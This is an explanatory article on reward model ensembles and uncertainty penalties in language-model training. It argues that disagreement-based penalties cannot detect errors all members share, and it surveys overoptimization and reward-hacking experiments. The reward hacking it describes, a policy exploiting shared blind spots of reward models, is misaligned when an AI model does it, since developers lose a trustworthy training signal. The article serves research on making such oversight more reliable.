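# Why uncertainty penalties cannot catch errors every ensemble member shares

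## How a reward model ensemble penalizes uncertainty

A reward model is a model that rates how good a response is with a single number. Developers train it on people's judgements of which of two responses is better, then use it in place of those people because it would be impractical to ask a human about every output a language model produces during training. A reward model ensemble is a set of reward models, called members, that all score the same response. When the members' scores differ, at least one must be wrong. An uncertainty penalty lowers the reward more as this disagreement grows, so that training does little to reinforce responses whose scores are in doubt.

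The penalty depends on disagreement, so if every member makes the same mistake about a response, their scores agree and the penalty deducts nothing. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes disagreement as informative about errors specific to one judge but "blind to an error shared by all judges". How much this gap matters depends on how large the shared errors are and how they change when training strongly optimizes the score. The penalty is meant to address a failure of single reward models, and understanding that failure requires knowing how developers train and use them.

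### From preferences to a score

A training example consists of a prompt x, a response y⁺ that the judge preferred and a response y⁻ that the judge rejected. The judge gives no grades. To get from choices to scores, the standard approach relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. In it, the probability that a judge prefers y to y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

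P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model r to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the data. This loss is close to zero when the preferred response y⁺ scores well above y⁻, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when y⁻ scores higher. Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number.

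Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the result. This is harmless for a single reward model, but two ensemble members could rank every pair identically while their scores differ by a constant, and a naive measure of disagreement would count that constant as uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimators from ETH Zurich, therefore adds a term to the training loss that pulls scores towards zero. The paper describes this step as crucial and often overlooked.

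The score r is only a stand-in for true quality, written q, which the developers want to measure. Training fits r to the judges' choices on the responses they compared. For other kinds of response, the model extrapolates r from those comparisons.

### Two ways to optimize against the score

The policy is the model whose outputs developers want to improve. The simplest way to improve them is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the policy, scores each one, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Best-of-n optimizes only through this selection and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning updates the weights in many small steps so that the policy produces high-scoring responses more often. The usual algorithm in this literature is proximal policy optimization (PPO).

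Researchers measure how far either method has moved by the KL divergence, which compares the optimized policy's distribution of responses with the original one. It is zero when the two coincide. For best-of-n there is a formula for it:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives zero for n = 1 and about 5.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for n = 1,000. Beyond small values of n, each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples, so best-of-n takes a lot of compute long before it moves far.

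In reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a KL penalty from the reward:

reward = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_init(y | x)]

Here π is the current policy, π_init is the original one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A response that the current policy produces ten times as often as the original receives a penalty of 2.3β. The average log ratio over the current policy's responses is the KL divergence. The penalty is the same for a change that improves answers as for an equally large change that makes them worse. An uncertainty penalty is more selective because it applies only to responses on which the ensemble members disagree.

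### Overoptimization, measured with a "gold" model

If optimization goes far enough, the learned score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires true quality to fall as the learned score rises.

The effect was known from anecdotes, but measuring it carefully would have required an enormous number of human judgements at every stage of optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, and defined its score as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3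 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores throughout.

The gold score rose, peaked and came down again. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves had simple shapes:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and change smoothly with the size of the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at d = a/b, so the whole gain is lost when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions at n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The decline was milder with larger proxies and more training data. With fewer than about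 2,000 comparisons, proxies of any size hardly beat chance.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so figures in nats do not carry over from one method to the other. At a given distance from the original policy, the gold score was the same with or without a KL penalty. The penalty only made the run settle earlier, much as stopping it by hand would have done. This result may be sensitive to the experiment's settings. If it holds, a KL penalty limits damage by limiting how far the policy moves, but does not help distinguish good changes from bad ones.

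In any measurement made with the gold-model method, a fault that the gold model and the proxy share counts as quality. The gold model is itself a reward model, and in this experiment it had the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies. Gao and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They note that their set-up leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people really want, and that it might not transfer to real settings, for instance because reward models correlate substantially with one another.

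### Uncertain scores and noisy labels

A prediction about which of two responses people will prefer can be uncertain for two reasons. The responses may be about equally good, so people asked to choose between them will disagree. This uncertainty is called aleatoric. It is irreducible, and here it amounts to noise in the labels. Alternatively, the training data may contain few similar pairs, so models that fit the data equally well make different predictions. This uncertainty is called epistemic. It comes from limited knowledge, and more or better data could reduce it.

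The two add up. Let p be the probability that one model gives to "y is preferred". Across a range of models that all fit the data, the variance of the label is

variance of p across models + average of p(1 − p) across models

where the leading term is the epistemic part and the other is the noise. Suppose every model gives p = 0.5. The epistemic part is zero and the noise is 0.25. Now suppose half the models give 0.9 and half give 0.1. The average prediction is still 0.5 and the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it is now epistemic. A single model that reported 0.5 would look the same in both cases; an ensemble separates them, with its members serving as a small sample of the models that fit.

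The Bradley–Terry formula treats the judge's choice as random and the reward behind it as a fixed function. *RewardUQ* points out that any uncertainty about the reward is then epistemic. Some researchers instead assume the reward itself is noisy, and train a reward model to output both a mean and a variance for each score, with the variance describing that noise. A penalty based on this variance would address a different problem, because it would lower the scores of responses that divide people, however much data the model had about them.

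### Rules for combining the members

Suppose an ensemble has J members, member j gives a response the score r_j, and r̄ is the average of the J scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning these scores into one reward: the mean r̄, the lowest r_j, and the mean minus λ times the variance of the r_j. Later work commonly subtracts κ times the standard deviation instead, so the reward resembles the lower end of a confidence interval.

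In a made-up case, five ensemble members score response A at 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and response B at 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 4.0. The 4.0 comes from a member with a fault that B triggers.

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.20 | B |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.50 | A |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.00 | 0.22 | A |
| Mean − 1 × standard deviation | 0.94 | −0.20 | A |

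Averaging reduces the fault to a fifth of its size, which is not enough here. A search over thousands of responses will tend to find cases like B, and the mean offers no other protection against them. The other rules are conservative because they protect against the outlier by giving up some reward on responses that may be good.

Taking the minimum score requires no tuning, but it becomes harsher as the ensemble grows, because the lowest of ten scores tends to be below the lowest of five. Subtracting λ times the variance from the mean is sensitive to the scale of the scores. If every score doubles, the mean doubles but the variance quadruples, so a value of λ that suits one ensemble may be wrong for another. Using the standard deviation instead of the variance avoids this problem, because it doubles along with the mean.

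Coste and colleagues state that optimizing under the minimum rule will not lead to overoptimization as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. If some r_j is no higher than the true reward q, then the lowest r_j is no higher than q either, so the response is at least as good as its score. The member can differ from one response to the next, but there must be one for every response that the search can reach, and the members need a common zero point for "overestimate" to mean anything. Strictly, the condition guarantees less than Coste and colleagues claim. It rules out a high score for a bad response, but quality could still fall towards the score as the score rises. If all J members overestimate the same response, the minimum overestimates it too, so a bad response can get a high score.

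### Cheaper ways to get an uncertainty estimate

Training J separate reward models costs J times as much as training one, and scoring with them does too. *RewardUQ* sorts the methods in use roughly as follows:

- Full ensembles train several reward models from different random seeds, sometimes on resampled versions of the data.
- A shared backbone with several heads uses one language model to turn the response into a list of features, which several small output networks then score.
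- Low-rank adapters (LoRA) give each member its own small set of trainable weights inside a common, otherwise frozen model.
- Monte Carlo dropout scores the response repeatedly with one model, switching off random units each time, and takes the spread of the results.
- The Laplace approximation keeps a single model and fits a bell-shaped distribution around its best weights, often only those of the last layer. The resulting uncertainty is large for features that the training comparisons hardly covered, which brings it close to estimators based on distance from the training data.

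The ETH researchers compared the last four on language models from the Qwen 3 family and found no overall winner. For the heads and the Laplace method, starting from a model already fine-tuned for reward modelling mattered more than the choice of estimator. The researchers judged accuracy and calibration on a fixed benchmark and deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so their results are weak evidence of which estimates stay reliable under optimization. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on a different reward-model design, cites an earlier comparison in which LoRA ensembles were less prone to reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads. One would expect this if members that share nearly all their weights also share most of their errors.

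### The strongest early case for the penalty

Coste and colleagues describe their work as the first to use ensembles against overoptimization in the fine-tuning of language models on human feedback, and their results remain the best argument for the method. They recreated the gold-model experiment with openly available models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Both came from the Pythia family of language models. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model of human preferences from the AlpacaFarm project.

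For each of 46,000 prompts, the gold model chose between two responses. A second version of the data had 25% of the labels flipped, because human annotators often disagree in about a quarter of cases or more. The five members of each ensemble shared the same pretrained starting point, data and training settings. They differed only in random seed, which changed the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. Best-of-n ran up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats of KL divergence. Generating and scoring that many responses for 1,000 prompts took about 700 A100 GPU-hours.

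In best-of-n, the minimum rule and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, with or without label noise. The plain mean overoptimized once the labels were noisy. For the 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules ended with higher gold scores than the average single model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

The two conservative rules were less effective in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, they reduced overoptimization but did not end it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.01 ended it without notably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to end overoptimization, and performance fell considerably. So the two penalties seem to have different effects. A light KL penalty plausibly keeps the policy among responses where the members' disagreement is still informative, and the uncertainty penalty then determines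 which of those responses the policy favors.

The variance among ensemble members during these runs fits that account. With noisy labels, optimizing the mean increased the variance about 2.5 times during training, whereas a variance penalty held the increase to about 20%. The variance also started much higher with noisy labels than with clean ones, so label noise does add to the disagreement, because noisy labels constrain the members' predictions less.

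Averaging the members' scores accounts for most of the ensemble's improvement in best-of-n, and the variance penalty helps mainly in reinforcement learning. The paper also reports how often, in the runs with noisy labels, the gold model scored an ensemble policy's answer above that of a policy optimized against a single member. In best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter reward models, the plain mean won 57.8% of these comparisons and the variance penalty 58.2%, a difference well within the spread between members. With the 1.3-billion-parameter models, the figures were 72.3% and 73.8%. The gap was wider in reinforcement learning, where the mean won 56.2% and the penalty 63.1% with the largest reward models, and 50.8% and 59.0% with the smallest.

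The results held for most reasonable values of λ, and four members did about as well as five. The ensemble runs also stayed stable when the researchers extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained by reinforcement learning on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub for a variety of airlines. The ensemble policies left out this repetition. But the policy trained with the minimum rule placed Seattle-Tacoma airport about 43 miles away and the one trained with the variance rule placed it about 70 miles away, so at least one of them confidently gave a wrong distance.

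Some features of the experiment favoured the penalty. Changing only the random seed produced members with quite different weaknesses. In one set of five, the member with the worst validation loss avoided overoptimization in best-of-n, while others with better losses did not. The label errors were random flips, so they were not biased towards any particular kind of response. The experiment also measured success with another reward model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) reached a more cautious conclusion, finding that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

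### A current use

The method has since spread beyond chatbots. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), from ByteDance's e-commerce recommendation team, describes a system that assembles the list of products, videos, livestreams and advertisements that a shopper sees. Its reward models learn from logged clicks and purchases instead of explicit preference judgements. Three reward models with different random starting weights, each trained on a different portion of the data stream, score every candidate list for clicks, orders and sales value. For each objective, the reward is the mean of the three models' scores minus 0.01 times their standard deviation.

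In a live test on shoppers, the team compared a policy trained against a single reward model with one trained against the ensemble. The reward models estimated that the single-model policy raised sales value by 33.7% over the older production system, and the ensemble policy by 28.7%. But actual sales per user rose by 1.41% with the single-model policy and 2.63% with the ensemble policy. Overoptimization of a single model would produce this kind of reversal, although the team notes that the two measures are different things and that the test does not establish the cause. The test also does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the ensemble also brought averaging and differently trained members. A deduction of one hundredth of a standard deviation can change the order of two lists only when their mean scores are almost equal, so averaging probably accounted for most of the ensemble's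 effect here as well. The team calls the penalized score a conservative heuristic with no statistical guarantee and states that "Bias shared by all ensemble members remains uncorrected."

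## What disagreement measures and what it leaves out

That an uncertainty penalty leaves shared errors uncorrected follows from a few lines of algebra. Write the score that member j gives a response as

r_j = q + c + u_j

where q is the true quality of the response, c is the shared error and u_j is the member-specific error. If every member adds two points to an answer because it is long, those two points belong to c. If only member 3 overrates the answer by half a point, because of the random order of its training examples, the half point belongs to u_3. To make the split exact, imagine that developers train endlessly many members by the same procedure. Their average error on the response is c, and u_j is the distance between member j's error and that average.

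Disagreement is meaningful only if the members' scores share a common scale. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* therefore first shifts and rescales each member's scores using separate calibration data. Even then, one member may score every response to a particular prompt too high, which raises the disagreement on that prompt.

### The shared error cancels

The mean of the J scores is r̄ = q + c + ū, where ū is the average of the member-specific errors. Subtracting it from member j's score gives

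r_j − r̄ = u_j − ū

Both q and c cancel. This step doesn't rely on probability, so it holds for every response and for a shared error of any size. Disagreement is the average of the squares of these differences, so it depends only on member-specific errors.

To compare disagreement with the error of the ensemble's mean score, assume that c and the u_j are independent of one another, that they average zero over the responses to a prompt, and that every u_j has the same variance Var(u). Then

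variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

Averaging divides the variance of the member-specific errors by J but doesn't change the shared error. Expected disagreement is slightly less than Var(u), by a fraction 1/J, because the members' mean moves with their errors.

An ensemble of five members with Var(u) = 1 has an expected disagreement of 0.8. With no shared error, the variance of its mean's error is 0.2. A shared error with Var(c) = 4 raises that variance to 4.2, which is 21 times as large, but leaves expected disagreement at 0.8. An ensemble of twenty members with Var(u) = 10 and no shared error has an expected disagreement of 9.5, but the variance of its mean's error is only 0.5. An ensemble whose members disagree widely can therefore have a more accurate mean than one whose members agree closely.

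For a single response, disagreement may not be informative about ū. If the u_j follow a normal distribution with the same variance for every response, their sample variance is independent of their sample mean, by a standard theorem, so the penalty would subtract noise. The penalty can work only because real errors don't meet these conditions. One member may occasionally overrate a response by a large amount, which raises both the disagreement and the mean. Or the spread of the errors may vary between responses, with some much harder to score than others.

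### How many members an ensemble is worth

Let σ² = Var(c) + Var(u) be the variance of one member's error. The correlation between the errors of two members is then ρ = Var(c)/σ², the shared fraction of that variance. With this notation, the variance of the mean's error becomes σ²/J_eff, where

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

is the effective number of members, meaning the number of independent members that would average out error equally well. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they know from Leslie Kish's work of 1965, to discount interviews with people whose answers resemble one another.

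| Members J | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

As J grows, J_eff approaches 1/ρ from below. With ρ = 0.4, five members are equivalent to about 1.9 independent members, and adding more can never raise that number above 2.5. Using a hundred members instead of five takes twenty times as much compute and lowers the variance of the mean's error from 0.52σ² to 0.41σ².

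In the same notation, expected disagreement is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. This and the variance of the mean's error add up to σ², so each member's error variance splits into a part that survives averaging and a part that appears as disagreement. For five members with ρ = 0.4, the parts are 0.52σ² and 0.48σ². As ρ rises, more of the error variance remains in the mean and less appears as disagreement, which is the part a penalty responds to. At ρ = 1, disagreement is zero and the ensemble is no better than a single reward model.

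Developers cannot calculate ρ from the scores alone, because ρ is the correlation between the members' errors, and finding those errors requires knowing q. Two members' scores can be highly correlated either because both track quality well or because both have the same fault.

### Why no other statistic of the scores would do better

Variance is a crude summary of J scores, so one might hope that a subtler statistic could pick out the shared error. *Evaluator Ensembles* rules this out with a proof of two lines. Let h be any function that assigns a number to each response. Suppose that true quality is q + h instead of q, and that each member's error is smaller by h. Member j's score is then

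(q + h) + (c − h) + u_j = q + c + u_j = r_j

Every member gives every response the same score as before. Any quantity computed from the scores also stays the same, whether it is the variance, the gap between the highest and lowest score, or a pattern across a million responses. (The paper requires h to average zero over the candidate responses, which only preserves the convention that errors average zero. A constant added to the quality of every response would not change which one is best.)

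The function h is arbitrary, so we can choose h = c. Under that choice, the members share no error and are right about everything they agree on. The scores fit this case exactly as well as one in which the shared error is enormous. In statistical terms, the scores do not identify the shared error, and collecting more scores or adding more members doesn't change that.

Ruling out some choices of h requires either evidence about q from outside the scores or an assumption about the form of quality and error. *Evaluator Ensembles* cites CARE, a method that makes such an assumption. CARE models the scores as a mixture of hidden quality and hidden confounders, and it provably recovers quality without correct labels if the mixture has the assumed structure. The reliability of such a method depends on how well its assumption holds.

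The cancellation also limits a common check on overoptimization, in which developers train two reward models on separate halves of the data, optimize a policy against one and measure the result with the other. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment of this kind by Bai and colleagues. The policy's scores improved on both reward models, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. That gap equals u_1 − u_2, so it is evidence of member-specific error. The improvement on both models could reflect better quality, a growing shared error, or both. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the two models came from the same pretraining data, which limits how much they can differ.

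### What each rule does with a shared error

Putting r_j = q + c + u_j into the rules for combining members gives:

- mean: q + c + ū
- minimum: q + c + the lowest u_j
- mean minus λ times the variance: q + c + ū − λ · (variance of the u_j)

Rules for combining the ensemble's scores, such as the median or the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, include the shared error at full weight, because raising every score by t raises the combined reward by t. When two responses have the same member-specific errors, each of these rules prefers the one with the larger q + c, where q is the response's true quality and c is the shared error.

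Taking the minimum can offset some shared overestimate. Coste and colleagues require that at least one member does not overestimate the response, which in this notation means that c plus the lowest u_j is zero or less. If the lowest member-specific error is −0.2, the minimum can offset a shared overestimate of up to 0.2, but it reduces a shared overestimate of 5 only to 4.8. A variance penalty can similarly offset some shared overestimate, by an amount that depends on λ and on how far the members disagree.

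Monte Carlo dropout fits the same description, where u_j is the error that depends on which units are switched off and c is the error that remains whichever units are off. The proof does not depend on where the J scores come from, so it applies unchanged to dropout and to ensembles of output heads or low-rank adapters.

The argument needs one more step for the Laplace approximation, because its uncertainty does not come from differences between scores. If h is zero for every response in the training data, the judges' choices there remain as likely as before, whatever values h takes elsewhere. The trained model, its score for a new response and its uncertainty about that score all stay the same, even when h changes the true quality of that response. The method can still assign high uncertainty to an unfamiliar response on which several separately trained reward models would have agreed. But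 this relies on the assumption that unfamiliar responses are risky, so it protects only against shared errors for which that assumption is true.

### An example with three responses

Five members score three responses. The penalty weight is 0.5, the value that Coste and colleagues found to work best in best-of-n.

| Response | Scores | True quality | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
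| A | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| B | 5.0, 5.2, 4.8, 5.1, 4.9 | 0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.99 |
| C | 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.0 | −2.52 |

Response C has a member-specific error, because one member overrates it by 8 points while the other four score it correctly. If A and C were the only candidates, the mean would select C, but applying the penalty would select A, the better response.

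Response B has a shared error of 5. Its scores have the same variance as A's, 0.02, so the penalty subtracts the same amount from each, 0.01, and no value of λ can change their order. All three rules select B, the worst of the three responses.

Now suppose the members are right about B and its true quality is 5. The scores in the table stay the same, but B is now the best response by a wide margin. A rule that rejected B based on its scores would be correct in the original case and badly wrong in this one. A developer who knew that quality never exceeds 3 could confidently reject B, but the scores don't provide that knowledge.

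The penalty can also do harm, by rejecting a good response that the members disagree on in favor of a bad one that they all misjudge in the same way. Suppose we add a response D with a true quality of 6 and scores of 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. Its mean is 6, so selecting by the plain mean picks D, the best response. Its variance is 4, which lowers its penalized score to 4.0, so selecting by the penalized score picks B instead.

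### Disagreement could still be a warning sign

Penalties may still help against shared errors. The proof shows what the scores can establish by themselves, but not how often shared and member-specific errors occur together in practice. If responses that cause one kind of error usually cause the other too, disagreement would warn of both.

A small change to the model shows how this could happen. Give each response a scale s, which is small for responses like those in the training data and large for unfamiliar ones. Let c = s·a and u_j = s·b_j, where a and the b_j are independent, average zero and have fixed variances. Then

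expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · s² · Var(b)

expected squared shared error = s² · Var(a)

Both grow with s². The shared error still cancels out of the disagreement on every response, and c and u_j remain uncorrelated. But the responses with the most disagreement now have the largest shared errors on average, and an uncertainty penalty in effect penalizes unfamiliarity. Members tend to diverge where the training data constrain them least, and they are plausibly also least accurate there.

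Some experiments with penalties fit this account. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) used low-rank adapters as ensemble members and optimized a policy to summarize text. Optimizing the members' mean score led to significant overoptimization. Adding an uncertainty penalty kept disagreement within a moderate range and eliminated the overoptimization. With the penalty, the learned score ended lower and the gold score ended higher, so part of the learned reward lost to the penalty had not reflected quality. But the penalty would have had this effect even if it had removed only member-specific errors, so the higher gold score doesn't show which kind of error went away. The same is true of the gains that Coste and colleagues reported.

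The model ties shared errors to unfamiliar responses, but some arise on familiar ones, where the model suggests the warning would fail. If the people who labelled the data preferred confident answers whether or not they were correct, the training set would contain many examples of this preference and the members would learn it well. They would then disagree little about a confident wrong answer, even though their shared error was large.

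### How closely disagreement follows error

Early evidence on whether disagreement tracks error was discouraging. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, fine-tuned ensembles from a single pretrained language model to judge summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Each member had its own random final layer and a random selection of the training data. To measure error, they used a variant of the gold-model method in which an "oracle" trained on the full set of human comparisons supplied the labels, and its predicted probabilities counted as the truth. For each pair of summaries, they compared the variance of the members' predictions with the distance between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's.

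The rank correlation between variance and error was 0.25 with 3 members and rose to 0.36 with 42, the best result in the study. A value of 1 would mean that variance and error ranked the comparisons in the same order, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. Gleave and Irving calculated that the estimated uncertainty explained at most 13% of the variation in error. In a separate test with human labels, choosing which comparisons to label by how much the members disagreed was no better than choosing at random. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, since summaries it gave a 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time, but disagreement among its members did little to show which predictions were wrong.

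Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Extrapolating from the trend, they also speculated that thousands of members might give adequate estimates. The decomposition gives a reason to doubt that extrapolation. Adding members makes the estimate of the spread of the u_j more precise, which could account for the rise from 0.25 to 0.36, but once that estimate is precise, further members provide no information about c. The study covered one task and used models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, so its exact figures may not carry over to current reward models.

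*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) found a clearer relationship. The researchers trained five preference models, which read two responses together and predict which one is better. Each model learned from a different set of prompts, with labels supplied by a language model. They then tested the ensemble's average prediction on 37,614 new comparisons. In the tenth of comparisons with the least disagreement among the five models, the prediction matched the language model's choice 92.0% of the time. That rate fell steadily as disagreement rose, to 59.4% in the tenth with the most.

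Disagreement therefore helps predict error, though less than those two figures suggest. If we randomly pick one comparison that the ensemble got wrong and one that it got right, the wrong one has the higher variance 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The ensemble was wrong on 24.3% of all comparisons, so discarding the tenth with the most disagreement would remove only about a sixth of the errors. Even where the members agreed most closely, 8% of their joint predictions were wrong.

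Formenti and colleagues then tried to expose hidden errors by training two policies against each other, one to write responses that keep disagreement low and the other to write rival responses that make it as high as possible. They flagged any comparison whose variance exceeded a threshold, set to flag a tenth of the untrained policies' comparisons. Among the trained policies' comparisons, the flag caught 49.2% of the cases in which the ensemble reversed the correct preference and missed the rest, even though one policy had learned to provoke disagreement. For the untrained policies, the published rates imply that it caught about 13% of the reversals, hardly more than the 10% that random flagging would catch. The researchers call the link between disagreement and error heuristic, because members may agree on an incorrect preference.

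For most of its methods, *RewardUQ* drew an interval of two standard deviations on either side of each response's mean score, and counted a prediction as confident if the two responses' intervals did not overlap. A confident prediction is false when the worse response's whole interval lies above the better one's. A large shared error would look like this on a benchmark with known answers, although a small ensemble could also produce the pattern by chance.

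The researchers trained reward models from language models of up to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy generally improved or levelled off as the models grew. The rate of confident false predictions fell, but more slowly than the rate of confident true ones rose. A score that rewards justified confidence and penalizes unjustified confidence improved less and less with size, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in the larger models. Calibration was mostly reasonable, with an average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies that was typically no more than 0.10. One exception was an ensemble of output heads on a general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model, where the ensemble's uncertainty bounds became much less reliable.

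Good calibration gives only limited protection against errors that an optimizer can exploit. Suppose an ensemble gives each of 1,000 responses a 90% chance of being the better one, and 900 of them are. Its calibration is perfect, but it still overrates the other 100. The 90% is accurate for a response drawn at random, but an optimizer may select mostly from the overrated 100.

Gleave and Irving used a model in place of the truth, as did Formenti and colleagues, and this hides any fault that the model shares with the ensemble. *Evaluator Ensembles* avoids this in one test by using school mathematics problems, whose answers can be checked. Five reward models picked from 32 candidate answers to each of 120 problems. The plain mean chose a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems and the uncertainty penalty for 10.8%, a difference of one problem. More than a third of the problems had a correct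 answer among the candidates, so on most of these the ensemble preferred a wrong answer, with or without the penalty. The test was small and the model that wrote the answers was weak, so the result cannot rule out a modest benefit from the penalty.

### The claim that survives

An uncertainty penalty lowers the score of a response with a shared error whenever the members disagree about that response for other reasons, so the claim that such penalties cannot catch shared errors is false in its strongest form. The measurements suggest that disagreement and error tend to rise together, but they do not show how far this holds for shared errors. Each experiment measured the ensemble's total error, which includes any member-specific error left after averaging, and this leftover error may account for much of the correlation.

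For given member-specific errors, the penalty deducts the same amount whether the shared error c is 0 or 50. It protects against c only if c is correlated with disagreement among the members. That correlation depends on the particular members, training data and responses, and developers cannot confirm it from the scores. When the members agree closely on a wrong score, as they do for response B, the penalty provides no protection.

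Optimizing against the penalized score can also change the correlation. Most of these measurements used responses that had not been selected for high scores. A policy trained on the penalized score moves towards responses with a high q + c and little disagreement, where a shared error can be large while the penalty stays small.

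## Why ensemble members make the same errors

Whether an error belongs to the shared error c or to a member's own error u_j depends on how developers build the ensemble. The shared error includes the effects of everything that training keeps the same for every member, such as the labels, the pretrained model and the architecture. Members' scores can differ only because of what varies between them, which in Coste and colleagues' ensembles was the random seed used for fine-tuning.

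Developers can therefore move some errors between the shared term c and the member-specific term u_j. If five members start from one pretrained model, its quirks are part of c. If each member starts from a different pretrained model, the quirks that differ become part of u_j, where averaging shrinks them and a penalty responds to them. This works for only some causes of shared error, and the causes also differ in how more training data affects them.

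### Labels that lean one way

Suppose labellers overrate confident answers, choosing as if a response of quality q had quality q + b, where b is 1 for a confident answer and 0 otherwise. With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at r = q + b, up to a constant. Every member that trains well approaches this function, so the shared error c approaches b and each member's individual error u_j approaches zero.

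Ensemble members trained on limited data differ from one another, but they differ less as the data grow. If each member trains on its own sample of N comparisons, the variance of their scores typically falls in proportion to 1/N. A variance of 0.4 at 1,000 comparisons would fall to about 0.004 at 100,000, and a variance penalty would shrink to a hundredth of its size. The members would still overrate confident answers by one point.

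Random labelling mistakes do less lasting harm. Suppose 25% of labels flip at random, as in the noisy experiments of Coste and colleagues. A response that would win with probability p under correct labels then wins with probability 0.25 + 0.5p. This is above one half exactly when p is, so one could still identify the better response with enough data.

Labelling mistakes that favour one kind of answer can bias every ensemble member in the same direction. Suppose labellers wrongly pick the confident answer in 30% of the cases where a hedged one is better, and wrongly pick the hedged answer in only 10% of the opposite cases. If the confident answer is better with probability p, labellers pick it with probability 0.3 + 0.6p, which is above one half whenever p is above 1/3. Members that fit these labels perfectly would all favour a confident answer that has only a 40% chance of being better. *What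 Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026), a theoretical paper on choosing between classifiers without correct labels, proves more generally that equal error rates in the labels create no shared bias, while unequal rates can shift every candidate classifier in the same direction. The candidates' predictions do not reveal this shift.

The paper also analyses a possible remedy, judging each candidate by how often it departs from the majority. This measure fully penalises an error that a candidate makes alone but rewards one that it shares with a wrong majority. A developer who dropped the most dissenting member of an ensemble could therefore be dropping the only one without the bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) raises a similar concern about its own method, which trains a policy on the verdicts of several language models and discards the responses on which they disagree most. The discarded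 responses could include some where only one judge noticed a safety problem.

### Parameter uncertainty and model inadequacy

More data also doesn't help when no member can represent the difference between a good response and a bad one. For example, an ensemble's reward models might all read only the first 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) of a response. If two research summaries are identical up to that point, but one then reports a correct result and the other an invented one, each model must give both summaries the same score, whatever its weights. At least one summary therefore gets a wrong score, and the models may agree on that score perfectly.

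*Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes parameter uncertainty from model inadequacy, which are often grouped together as "epistemic uncertainty". Parameter uncertainty is doubt about which parameter values are right within a given class of models. Model inadequacy means that no parameter values in the class can express the truth. More data reduces parameter uncertainty and can eventually eliminate it, but inadequacy remains because even with unlimited data the ensemble members only converge on the best fit their class allows. In the notation used here, if that best fit is f, then every r_j approaches f, c approaches f − q, and disagreement approaches zero.

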